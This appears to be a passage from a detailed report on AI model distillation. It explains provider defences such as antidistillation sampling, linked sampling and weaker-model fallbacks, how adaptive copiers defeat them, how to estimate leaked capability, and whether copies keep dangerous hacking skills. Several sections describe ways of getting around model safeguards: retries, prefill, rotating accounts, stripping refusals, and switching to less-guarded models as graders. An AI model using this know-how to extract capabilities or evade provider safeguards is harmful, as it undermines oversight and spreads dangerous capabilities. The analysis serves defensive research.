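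The result for removing the working is odd too. Jiang describes stripping it from the teacher's finished responses, which should leave the final answers as correct as before. Yet the teacher's score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, a relative drop of 84%. The stripping probably damaged or lost many answers, so the student may have done worse because of bad answers as well as missing steps. A provider that hides a separate reasoning trace and returns the finished answer intact should see a much smaller drop in the quality of its customers' answers, but it may also get less protection than the table suggests.

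### Antidistillation sampling

A provider can also change the answer while the model is writing it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling*. Their method favours tokens likely to harm a student model trained on them, while keeping to tokens the teacher might plausibly have written anyway.

The provider doesn't know which student the copier will train, so it substitutes a small model of its own, called the proxy. It also chooses a task to protect, such as solving math problems, and measures the proxy's loss on that task, which is higher when the proxy performs worse.

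Suppose the teacher is about to write its next token, and v is one of the candidates. A student trained on v would adjust its parameters to make v more probable. For the proxy, one such training step is

θ_P⁺ = θ_P + η ∇log p(v | c; θ_P)

Here θ_P stands for the proxy's parameters before the step and θ_P⁺ for its parameters afterwards. The context c is the prompt plus everything the teacher has written so far, and p(v | c; θ_P) is the probability that the proxy gives to v in that context. The symbol ∇ means the gradient with respect to the proxy's parameters, the direction of change that increases a quantity fastest, and η is the size of the step. If ℓ is the loss on the protected task, the harm done by training on v is

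Δ(v) = ℓ(θ_P⁺) − ℓ(θ_P)

A positive Δ(v) means the training step made the proxy worse. Calculating Δ(v) directly would be far too slow, because for each token the teacher generates, the provider would have to repeat the training step and the whole test for every token in the vocabulary.

Savani and colleagues avoid this with an approximation. For a very small step, Δ(v)/η approaches the inner product of two gradients, ∇ℓ(θ_P) and ∇log p(v | c; θ_P). The inner product is positive when the two point in broadly the same direction, so that making v more probable also raises the loss. It doesn't matter which gradient comes first. The provider can therefore turn the calculation round and measure how much more probable v becomes when the proxy gets slightly worse at the task:

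Δ̂(v) = [log p(v | c; θ_P + εg) − log p(v | c; θ_P)] / ε

In this formula, g is ∇ℓ(θ_P), which the provider calculates once and stores, and ε is a small number (0.0001 in the tests). The parameters θ_P + εg define a second copy of the proxy that is slightly worse at the protected task. Running each copy once gives Δ̂, the estimated harm, for every token in the vocabulary.

The teacher then draws its next token with probability

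P(v) = (1/Z) exp[log p(v | c; θ_T)/τ + λΔ̂(v)]

where θ_T stands for the teacher's parameters and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature τ is the usual setting for randomness, with higher values making unlikely tokens more common. The weight λ controls how far the estimated harm can override the teacher's own preference. At λ = 0 the teacher writes normally.

In the following example with invented numbers, the teacher has three candidate tokens and τ is 1.

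| Token | Estimated harm Δ̂ | Probability at λ = 0 | At λ = 0.25 | At λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 60% | 49% | 38% |
| B | +1 | 30% | 40% | 52% |
| C | 0 | 10% | 11% | 10% |

At λ = 0.5, the harmful token B becomes more likely than A. But an equally harmful token that the teacher gives a one-in-a-million chance would remain very unlikely, because the adjustment multiplies its weight by only e^0.5, or about 1.65. This keeps the text readable. The method can still lead the teacher to a wrong answer, because slightly worse choices add up over several hundred tokens.

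Savani and colleagues tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school-level) and MATH (competition-level). The teacher had 7 billion parameters. The proxy and the student each had 3 billion but came from different model families, so the test did not rely on the provider knowing which model the copier would train. The teacher could keep 70% accuracy while its traces left the student worse than if it had never trained on them. When the researchers instead spoiled the traces by raising the temperature, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% to have the same effect on the student.

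An accuracy of 70% is still a serious loss for honest customers. Libon and colleagues read the GSM8K results as showing that the teacher loses about 20% of its accuracy for a 40% loss in the student's. Few providers would impose that on everyone, so they would first have to find the copier's accounts. Running the proxy twice also nearly doubles the computation for a teacher this small, though it would add little for a very large one. The loss ℓ measures one chosen task, so protecting mathematics does not necessarily protect programming.

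### What happens when the copier adapts

Savani and colleagues, like Jiang, assumed a passive copier, who asks each question once and trains on the answers. Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, argue that nobody can say whether such a defence works without specifying the copier's resources. They propose stating the query budget Q (how many requests the copier can make), the data budget D (how many different prompts they have), and the interface profile P (what the API lets them send and what it returns).

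A repeat of the GSM8K test used the same three models and kept D fixed at 5,231 problems, while varying Q and one feature of P. It focused on settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy, since a provider would be unlikely to accept less.

With Q equal to D, the copier had exactly the resources that Savani and colleagues had assumed. Cleaning up obvious flaws in the saved traces before training raised the student above its starting level at every setting tested, even the stronger ones, where training on them had appeared to do more harm than good in the original test. The provider can't prevent this cleaning because it needs no further queries.

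With twice as many queries as problems, the copier could ask again when an answer was wrong. At the three mildest settings, the student then recovered almost all of the accuracy it would have gained from an undefended teacher. A provider can't easily forbid repeated questions, because its own defence makes honest customers repeat theirs. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and all problems are equally hard, a customer needs about 1.4 (1/0.7) attempts per correct answer, or roughly 7,500 queries for 5,231 problems. Libon and colleagues gave the copier as many attempts as an honest user would need, and at the stronger settings this was enough for a near-complete recovery.

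The interface change involved prefill, which lets the customer supply the opening of the model's answer. Supplying a single word raised the student's accuracy by about another five percentage points. With a larger query budget, the student recovered almost fully at every setting. Some providers offer prefill, but Anthropic has removed it from its models since Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so a provider can block this method, though doing so makes the service somewhat less convenient.

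Mathematics suits a copier unusually well because the copier can recognise a wrong answer and ask again. This would be much harder with legal advice or a long piece of writing. Libon and colleagues also left the data budget unchanged, so their tests don't show how a shortage of good prompts would affect the defence. Spreading requests over many accounts, as proxy networks do, raises the query budget. Limits on accounts and altered answers therefore support each other, because a copier that can't ask again has to train on more of the spoiled text.

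A copier can also keep training the student after distillation. Savani and colleagues' method estimates the harm of learning from the teacher's text, but in reinforcement learning the student learns from its own scored attempts, so bad habits that lead to wrong answers should gradually disappear. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this and reached the conclusion in its title, using a student of only 0.5 billion parameters and traces altered at three strengths. Large laboratories routinely use reinforcement learning, so a defence that works only against a student fresh from distillation may only delay them.

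### Linking the answers that separate accounts receive

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against a copier with hundreds of accounts. The defence leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and changes only the random numbers used to choose among possible answers.

Normally, every request gets fresh random numbers, so ten accounts that ask the same question receive ten different solutions, and a student model learns more from ten solutions than from one. Under the new method, the provider groups queries by meaning and counts how many each account has sent in each group. The group and the count together determine the random numbers. For example, every account's first question about compound interest uses the same set, and every account's second question uses another. Ten accounts that each ask once therefore get very similar answers,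 while one customer who asks ten times gets the usual variety.

A customer with a single account loses nothing, because each answer is drawn from the same probabilities as before and successive answers remain independent. The provider can therefore apply the method to everyone without deciding who is suspicious, which avoids most of the harm from false positives. The method can still affect honest organisations that ask similar questions from several accounts, such as a research team running a large evaluation. Diao and colleagues recommend giving them approved access without the linked random numbers.

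The defence makes extra accounts less valuable to a copier. If K accounts send T queries each, the copier normally collects KT independent answers, and the bound on the gap between the student's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). Under the defence, in the simplest case, where the model generates outputs without a prompt, all K accounts receive the same T outputs and the bound shrinks only as 1/√T. With 100 accounts, the bound is ten times as large as without the defence. Real queries fall into several groups. If a campaign touches N of them, the bound has a main term proportional to 1/√(NT), plus an error from treating different queries as alike. With 100 accounts and 25 groups, the main term is only twice as large as without the defence.

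Diao and colleagues tested the method with a very large teacher, Qwen3.5-397B, and students of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They assumed the grouping was imperfect, with similar prompts sharing random numbers only 70% of the time.

| Test | Student | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on linked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
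| GSM8K (school maths) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH (competition maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH (competition maths) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The copier kept between 56% and 81% of its gain. That is a meaningful reduction for a defence that has no downside for most customers, but the student models still improved a great deal.

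The test also favoured the defence. Each problem appeared in ten different wordings, which meant that much of the copier's data consisted of repeated attempts at the same problems. A copier with ten times as many distinct problems would have fewer answers in common. The method would suit the near-identical prompts in Anthropic's first disclosure, but it would do little against forwarded customer requests because they cover so many subjects.

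A separate test on image models suggests that accurate grouping matters a lot. With 50 accounts, the student's error score rose only from 8.5 to 9.2 when grouping accuracy and the share of linked randomness were both 70%, but it rose to 21.1 when both were 90%. A copier who worked out how the provider groups queries could also arrange its requests to avoid matching answers. Diao and colleagues expect this to be difficult but don't guarantee that it can't be done.

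### Answering with a weaker model

When Claude Fable 5's classifiers detect a request related to distillation, cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry, Anthropic has the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead and notifies the user, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. A customer flagged by mistake still gets a competent answer and knows which model wrote it.

The copier also gets a competent answer from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. A laboratory whose own model is already about as good will learn little from it, but one further behind can still learn a good deal and will miss only what Fable 5 would have added.

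A copier may respond to stronger safeguards on one model by switching to others, as Anthropic says Zhipu did. Before releasing its model GLM-5.3, Zhipu allegedly used public data on software vulnerabilities to write hacking exercises for an American model to solve. After giving up on Fable, its employees turned to models they considered less well guarded. They collected solutions from another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

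The safeguards protected Fable's cybersecurity skills, but Zhipu found another model to learn from. The Tribune, citing Anthropic's October post, reports that an American government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable openly available model for cybersecurity so far. That assessment doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from copying, and Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Anthropic is the only source for the employees' motives. Still, the case suggests that a provider should protect its older models as well as its newest, particularly against use as graders, because a model can be a useful grader without being able to solve the problems itself.

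### Whether to alter answers in secret

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter the answers they send to suspected copiers. A copier that doesn't notice may waste weeks training on the altered answers, but one that does can discard them and switch accounts. Openly refusing a request or disclosing a fallback also helps the copier learn what triggers the classifier.

Secretly worsening answers can do serious harm when the provider has flagged an innocent account, which can happen often even with an accurate detector. A customer who is refused can appeal, and one who knows about a fallback can use another model for important work. But a customer who unknowingly receives worsened code will probably blame the prompt, or not notice the fault until the program breaks. Evaluations can also look like copying, so a researcher running one may publish a score that is too low.

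Anthropic has used both approaches. In June 2026, alongside Fable 5's visible fallback, it announced safeguards that users would not see, apparently aimed at people using Claude to develop competing models. These keep the user on Fable 5 but make it less effective, for example by modifying the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison (2026), who quoted the announcement on his blog, believed these were the first silent interventions of this kind that Anthropic had announced.

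Anthropic may have used such a measure before. Libon and colleagues cite a March 2026 leak of source code from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The code reportedly silently added descriptions of non-existent tools to the instructions in some sessions. A model trained on records of those sessions could learn to call tools that don't exist.

Keeping the alteration secret may also protect less than its supporters hope. A laboratory collecting millions of exchanges has the staff and data to run the quality checks that the three agencies describe, but a small business with one account does not. Innocent users may therefore be the least likely to discover the alteration.

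The objection is strongest against deliberately wrong answers, because someone may act on them. Hiding reasoning or linking random numbers doesn't make any answer less accurate, so a provider can keep the details of either method secret without misleading anyone about the answer. A provider that secretly lowers quality could state in its terms that it sometimes does so, without revealing when, and exempt researchers who register their evaluations. It should also record every answer it alters, so that if a customer later turns out to be innocent, it can tell them which answers to check and refund what they paid for them.

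## Estimating what the copy can do

Bans and altered answers affect only what a copier collects from then on. To judge what the copier has already gained, the owner needs to estimate the leaked capability, which is the difference between two scores on the same test:

leaked capability = score of the copier's model with the extracted answers − score it would have had without them

The estimate applies to one skill at a time, because a copier might gain 20 points in programming and nothing in law. Once the copier releases its model, the owner can measure the score of the model trained on the copied answers. The owner has to estimate what the model would have scored without those answers, because nobody built that version.

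*DeepSeek-R1*, a January 2025 paper from DeepSeek, came close to measuring both how much of a teacher's performance a student can reach and how much of that depends on the teacher. DeepSeek trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, in two ways and tested the results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning without a teacher brought the model to 47.0%. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's own R1 brought it to 72.6%, or 91% of R1's score of 79.8%. But if a competitor had taken those examples without permission, the leaked capability would have been only 25.6 points, because the base model could reach 47.0% without a teacher.

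The number of exchanges is a poor substitute for this calculation, because datasets with similar numbers of exchanges can contain very different amounts of text. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, the public training set Tülu 3 has about a million prompts and 500 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3 has 1.2 million prompts but about 10 billion tokens.

Nathan Lambert converted Anthropic's February figures into tokens in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought this was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. But he called quantity a crude measure,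 because researchers have often found that a particular teacher model's answers unexpectedly make a student model worse.

### Building the estimate from the logs

The owner first sorts the exchanges it has attributed to the campaign by subject, by which model answered, and by whether the answer contained reasoning. A thousand programming answers with full reasoning from the newest model may improve the copy more than a million short replies from an old one.

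It then removes duplicates and wrong answers, as the copier would. Exchanges in which the model graded or tidied up other text need separate treatment, because they may add no new examples. They can make up most of a campaign. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges during ten days of June 2026 to Zhipu, and says most of them were used to clean up material Zhipu had already distilled.

Next, the owner trains its own student models on samples of the sorted log. The base model should be as similar as possible to the copier's. Several of the accused developers publish their models' weights, so the owner may be able to start from the copier's previous model. The owner trains one student on 1,000 examples, another on 4,000 and so on, then tests them on questions that aren't in the log. Repeating each size with a different random sample shows how much of the variation in scores is due to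 chance.

Suppose the base model scores 30 on a programming test, and students trained on 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 examples score 39, 45, 51 and 57. (These numbers are invented.) Each fourfold increase adds 6 points, so each doubling adds 3. If the log contains 512,000 usable examples, which is three more doublings, the same trend would give a score of 66. The owner should check this by training at least one student on most of the log, because the gains may shrink as the number of examples grows.

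The student has now gained 36 points, but much of that gain may not depend on the extracted answers, since the copier could have sent the same prompts to an open model, which anyone can download. To test this, the owner can train another student on an open model's answers to those prompts, then put both students through reinforcement learning, as a large laboratory would.

| Comparison | Score without the extracted answers | Score with them | Difference |
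|---|---|---|---|
| Against the untrained base model | 30 | 66 | 36 |
| Against a student of an open model | 57 | 66 | 9 |
| The same two students after reinforcement learning | 70 | 74 | 4 |

In this example, the leaked capability is 4 points, a ninth of the apparent gain. Reinforcement learning could also widen the gap, because a model that never solves a type of task has no successes to learn from. If the extracted answers help the copier's model solve its first few tasks of that type, later training may build a large advantage from those successes.

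Other errors mostly lead the owner to underestimate the loss. The owner's log covers only the accounts it has found, and omits any data the copier bought from a vendor or collected from another company's model. The copier may also be better at choosing and mixing training data than the owner's team in a hurried experiment. But the copier may never have used some of the data in the log, so the owner should report a range for each skill instead of a single number.

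The owner also has to test the students for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Before these tests, it should remove any refusals the students have, because anyone with a copy's weights can do the same. It should also keep the students as secure as any other dangerous model. The results matter most in comparison with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If one of those already performs as well, the copying has added little danger, however large the campaign was.

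### What published students have gained

Early evidence suggested that copying worked badly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but on tests of knowledge and ability the copies closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but often got facts wrong. Training on more of ChatGPT's output hardly helped, while starting from a larger base model helped a lot.

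Narrow copying was the exception. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 20% before the additional training, and ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on a broad mixture of conversations lowered LLaMA's score to 15%, but training on just 6,000 ChatGPT examples written to resemble the test raised it to 27%. Copying selected skills, as the accused developers allegedly do, is more like the second experiment.

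Two years later, *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) achieved much more with fewer examples. The researchers started with 59,000 questions and picked 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They collected reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Qwen's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or to 56.7% when the researchers made it reason for longer. Gemini scored 60.0%. The test has only 30 problems, but solving seven more of them after training on 1,000 examples is still a large gain.

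The student is unlikely to have learned this much mathematics from 1,000 examples. Its base model probably had most of the knowledge already and learned from the traces how to work through a problem at length. The 2023 students had weaker base models and learned mostly from finished answers. A modern laboratory's base model is strong, so the owner can't rely on the older result for reassurance. But a laboratory that already has a good reasoning model would gain little from another 1,000 general examples of this kind.

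The other R1 students show how much the base model matters. DeepSeek trained six of them on the same 800,000 examples. On AIME 2024, those built on Qwen models scored as follows:

| Base model | Score after the same training |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% |

An owner who tested its log on a 1.5-billion-parameter student would therefore badly underestimate the score that a large laboratory could reach. The owner might still overestimate how much capability the answers added, because the laboratory's model would also have scored higher than the student before either was trained on them.

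Results from 2026 confirm that small students can gain a great deal. In Diao and colleagues' tests of linked answers, students trained on undefended answers gained between 15 and 50 points. There is less evidence about large laboratories. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert (posting as natolambert) put current fine-tuning sets at roughly a million prompts and described fine-tuning as only the start of a long process that ends with extensive reinforcement learning. He also noted that the best teacher is often a smaller model that people wouldn't expect. The builders of the leading fully open reasoning datasets have struggled to replace their existing teachers with the strongest models available. An owner therefore can't assume that students would gain the most from its best model.

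### What an early ban is worth

The curve from the owner's students also shows how much a copier loses when a ban cuts its campaign short. Suppose a copier plans to collect 100,000 useful examples a day for 80 days, so N = 8 million, and each doubling of the examples adds 3 points to its model's score. If the ban leaves it with only n examples, its model will score 3 × log₂(N/n) points lower than it would have with all N.

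| Day the campaign stops | Examples collected | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8,000,000 | 0 |
| 40 | 4,000,000 | 3 |
| 20 | 2,000,000 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 9 |
| 5 | 500,000 | 12 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 19 |

Stopping the campaign halfway lowers the copy's score by only 3 points. An owner that moves the ban from day 10 to day 5 gains as much as one that moves it from day 80 to day 40. A copier that has finished its 80 days would need 80 more to gain another 3 points, so it might do better to move on to a different skill.

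A gain of three points per doubling of the training examples is plausible for some tests. The s1 researchers also trained one student on all 59,000 examples and another on 1,000 chosen at random. The students scored 53.3% and 36.7% on AIME 2024, a difference of about 2.8 points per doubling. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the difference was only 1 point per doubling. A student trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples came within 3.3 points of the 59,000-example student on AIME. A copier that knows which prompts to send may therefore have most of what it wants before the owner notices anything.

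Extending such a curve to the largest campaigns gives implausible results. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba are nearly 190 times the number of examples used for the R1 students, or about 7.6 doublings. At 3 points per doubling, the 32-billion-parameter student would rise from 72.6% to about 95% on AIME 2024, far above R1's own score.

One problem with this comparison is that exchanges can repeat much of the same text. A model may need 50 requests to finish a long programming task, each repeating most of the conversation so far. If all of Alibaba's exchanges came from tasks of that length, they would represent about 3 million tasks, less than four times the R1 set. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples also exclude the wrong and unreadable answers it discarded, whereas Anthropic counted everything that passed through the accounts. The alleged campaign concentrated on programming,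 and millions more programming examples might not improve a model's mathematics.

### Testing a released model

Once the suspected copier releases a model, the owner can measure the score the copier achieved with the extracted answers instead of estimating it. The choice of tests matters because developers naturally report results that flatter their models. DeepSeek's reported results put DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, ran its own tests and found the model about eight months behind, level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026).

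| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (programming, unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

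The Chinese model was about as good as Opus 4.6 on the mathematics and science tests, but 16 points behind on the unpublished programming test. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it did not pick them to produce this result.

To combine tests of different difficulty, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))), and finds the values that best fit all the results. On the scale CAISI reports, a model that scores 200 points higher has about three times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus had roughly three times the odds of solving any task. An owner could put its own student models on the same scale and compare them with the released model.

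A week before CAISI published those results, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy made a similar claim about distilled models in general. In a memo dated 23 April 2026, it wrote that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation*, the office added that these models let foreign companies offer products that perform comparably on select benchmarks at lower cost. CAISI's results for DeepSeek fit this description, but they would also fit a model whose developer had prepared for well-known tests. The results also do not compare a student model with its teacher, and showing that a particular model learned from a particular teacher's outputs requires separate proof.

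An eight-month lag also doesn't measure how much capability leaked, because without the extracted answers DeepSeek might have been nine months behind, or fifteen. Comparing a developer's models from before and after a campaign doesn't isolate the effect of the answers either, because the developer will also have changed its data, its methods and often the size of the model. Even when the developer has released a model, the owner therefore still needs its own student models, which provide the only estimate of the score without the answers.

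### Whether a copy is as dangerous as the original

A copy is as dangerous as the original only if it has acquired the original's dangerous abilities, it lacks the original's safeguards, and someone releases or misuses it. Anthropic says that in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contained little about either subject.

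This could happen if the copier's base model had learned the relevant facts in its original training and lacked only the ability to plan and check many steps. Reasoning traces about ordinary software could supply that ability. But in its report, Anthropic gives no scores, sample sizes or base models for the research, and does not say whether reasoning traces from an openly available model would have the same effect. If so, the danger comes from reasoning data in general, and stopping the copying of Claude would do little to prevent it. Until Anthropic publishes the details, the claim is weak evidence about how much any real copier gained, but it is a good reason for owners to test their students on subjects that the log barely covers.

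Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a possible counterexample. The American agencies allege that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The British and American governments' testing bodies report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 exercises based on real browser flaws, while the most capable American models succeeded in an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

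The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests an explanation. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced hacking, so answers harvested from Claude would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little of it. That could leave Kimi K3 strong in general but weak at attacks. If that is right, safeguards on the original also limit what a copy can learn, and dangerous skills transfer less readily than Anthropic implies. A simpler explanation is that Kimi K3 may have been just a few months behind the best American models, which had made an unusually large jump in hacking ability that spring. Kimi K3 also did better than GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models, on both tests.

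There is stronger evidence that safeguards do not transfer. Many are separate systems on the owner's servers, such as classifiers, account bans and monitoring, and training on a model's answers cannot reproduce them. Models can also learn to refuse certain requests, and a student could in principle learn this from its teacher's refusals. But a copier has good reason to delete refusals from the training data, because the student learns nothing about the task from them. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, the White House also warned in its memo that copiers can remove guardrails meant to keep a model's answers neutral and truthful.

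The copier may add its own safeguards, but these have not been strong so far. In the joint tests, Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards. CAISI (2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American comparison models, though it resisted attempts to trick it better than other Chinese open-weight models. People who can run a model on their own machines can also remove its refusals with further training.

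Whether the copy becomes widely available depends on its developer. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and they can't undo this. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with outside partners, then released them under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify the model. Other developers may keep a copy private, which stops criminals from downloading it, but a government with influence over the developer might still get access.

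Even if all three conditions hold, the copy may still be less capable than the original. But an attacker would compare it with whatever else is available. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for their tests, so ordinary customers cannot get the hacking performance they measured. A less capable model without working safeguards could be more useful to a criminal than a better one that refuses. It can also be cheaper. In UK AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

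The institute has also measured how soon such abilities become available to everyone. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The estimate covers only hacking. The institute also warned that the shorter gap might not last, because it had not yet seen an open model match the large advances that closed models made in April.

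By September, GLM-5.3 had come close to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the closed models behind the April advance, on at least one test. Anthropic's red team found that GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of trials, against 6% for Mythos Preview, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had never succeeded. Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.3, reported that it was slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%), according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

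Anthropic alleges that Zhipu copied hacking skills from an American model before releasing GLM-5.3, so extracted answers may have contributed to this result, but nobody has shown how much. Zhipu says the model's hacking abilities emerged during post-training, the stage after initial training on large amounts of text. Both fine-tuning on copied answers and the developer's own reinforcement learning take place at that stage.

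Defenders can use the time before attackers get comparable tools to find and fix flaws. For dangerous capabilities, it may therefore be more useful for an owner to express what leaked as the number of months it saves attackers than as benchmark points.

### How much distillation explains

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI claim that Chinese developers as a group have gained a great deal of capability through distillation. The agencies call it the core of these companies' AI development rather than just a supplement. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

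Scale is weak evidence for that conclusion. It shows that the developers thought the answers were worth collecting, but answers can be cheap. As *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* points out, Moonshot would do this even if it helped only a little. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. But the figure was a poor guide to the model's full cost whether or not DeepSeek used distillation, because it covered only the final training run. DeepSeek said when it published the figure that it had excluded earlier research and experiments with data.

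Toner told the Senate in April that distillation clearly gives Chinese developers a boost, but that several other factors, some of them legitimate, matter at least as much. She described Chinese scientists and engineers as innovative, and warned that American companies also lose secrets through hacking and employees. She testified before Anthropic disclosed the much larger campaigns of the summer. Those campaigns make it more likely that the developers benefited, but they don't show by how much.

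Lambert is more sceptical, mostly because developers now do more reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning on a teacher's answers accounts for a smaller share of the final result. Most of the computing power in reinforcement learning goes into producing the model's own attempts, which another company's model can't make for it. Lambert thinks a teacher's answers still help a developer enter a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. He builds open models, so he has an interest in the reputation of open development, but anyone with enough computing power could test his argument.

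Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks a stronger model's answers are an excellent and efficient way to get a new model reasoning, especially if the developer adds them early. But he doesn't think Chinese developers would slow down much if they lost access to those answers.

Kimi K3 has become the main test case. Lambert doubts the agencies' claim about it and thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June 2026 and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Moonshot could have fine-tuned a model on Fable 5's answers within a few weeks, but it would have had little time for the reinforcement learning that normally follows. He argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that copying from closed American models made a relatively small contribution at most. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* takes a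 middle position. It accepts that distillation from Claude, probably much of it from Fable, played a part, but calls it "nothing close to the whole story".

The latter also notes that Kimi K3's preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, falls exactly on the trend for Chinese models. A large one-off gain from Fable should have put it above the trend. This doesn't rule out a steady benefit. If Chinese developers have been distilling American models since 2024, the trend already includes whatever they gained.

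The evidence supports Toner's position better than the agencies' claim or the view that distillation barely matters. Published experiments show that training on a teacher's answers can add tens of points to the score of a model that lacks a skill, and that the advantage shrinks when the developer has good alternatives. Moonshot and DeepSeek could measure how much the answers helped their own models by training one with them and one without, but they have no reason to publish the result. Anthropic says it has measured what distillation from Claude can achieve. If it published the students' base models, sample sizes and scores, outsiders could repeat the experiment with an open-weight teacher and estimate how much of the gain depends on Claude.

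## Testing whether a suspect model was trained on the outputs

CAISI could measure DeepSeek V4 Pro's abilities without knowing where they came from. To test for copying, the teacher's owner has to weigh whether the suspect's developer trained it on the teacher's answers or whether it came to resemble the teacher in some other way. Statisticians call the second, innocent explanation the null hypothesis, and reject it only if the evidence would be very unlikely were it true. The p-value measures how unlikely, so at p = 0.01, one innocent model in a hundred would look at least this suspicious by chance. As with flagged accounts, that doesn't mean there is only a 1% chance that this suspect is innocent.

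### Innocent reasons for a resemblance

Developers train their models on many of the same web pages. Those pages include many answers that people have copied from ChatGPT and other chatbots, so a developer can pick up a rival's text without querying the rival's model. Developers also use similar methods. If two laboratories apply reinforcement learning to the same public mathematics problems, their models will probably learn to check their work in similar ways. Two models may also resemble each other because both learned from a third.

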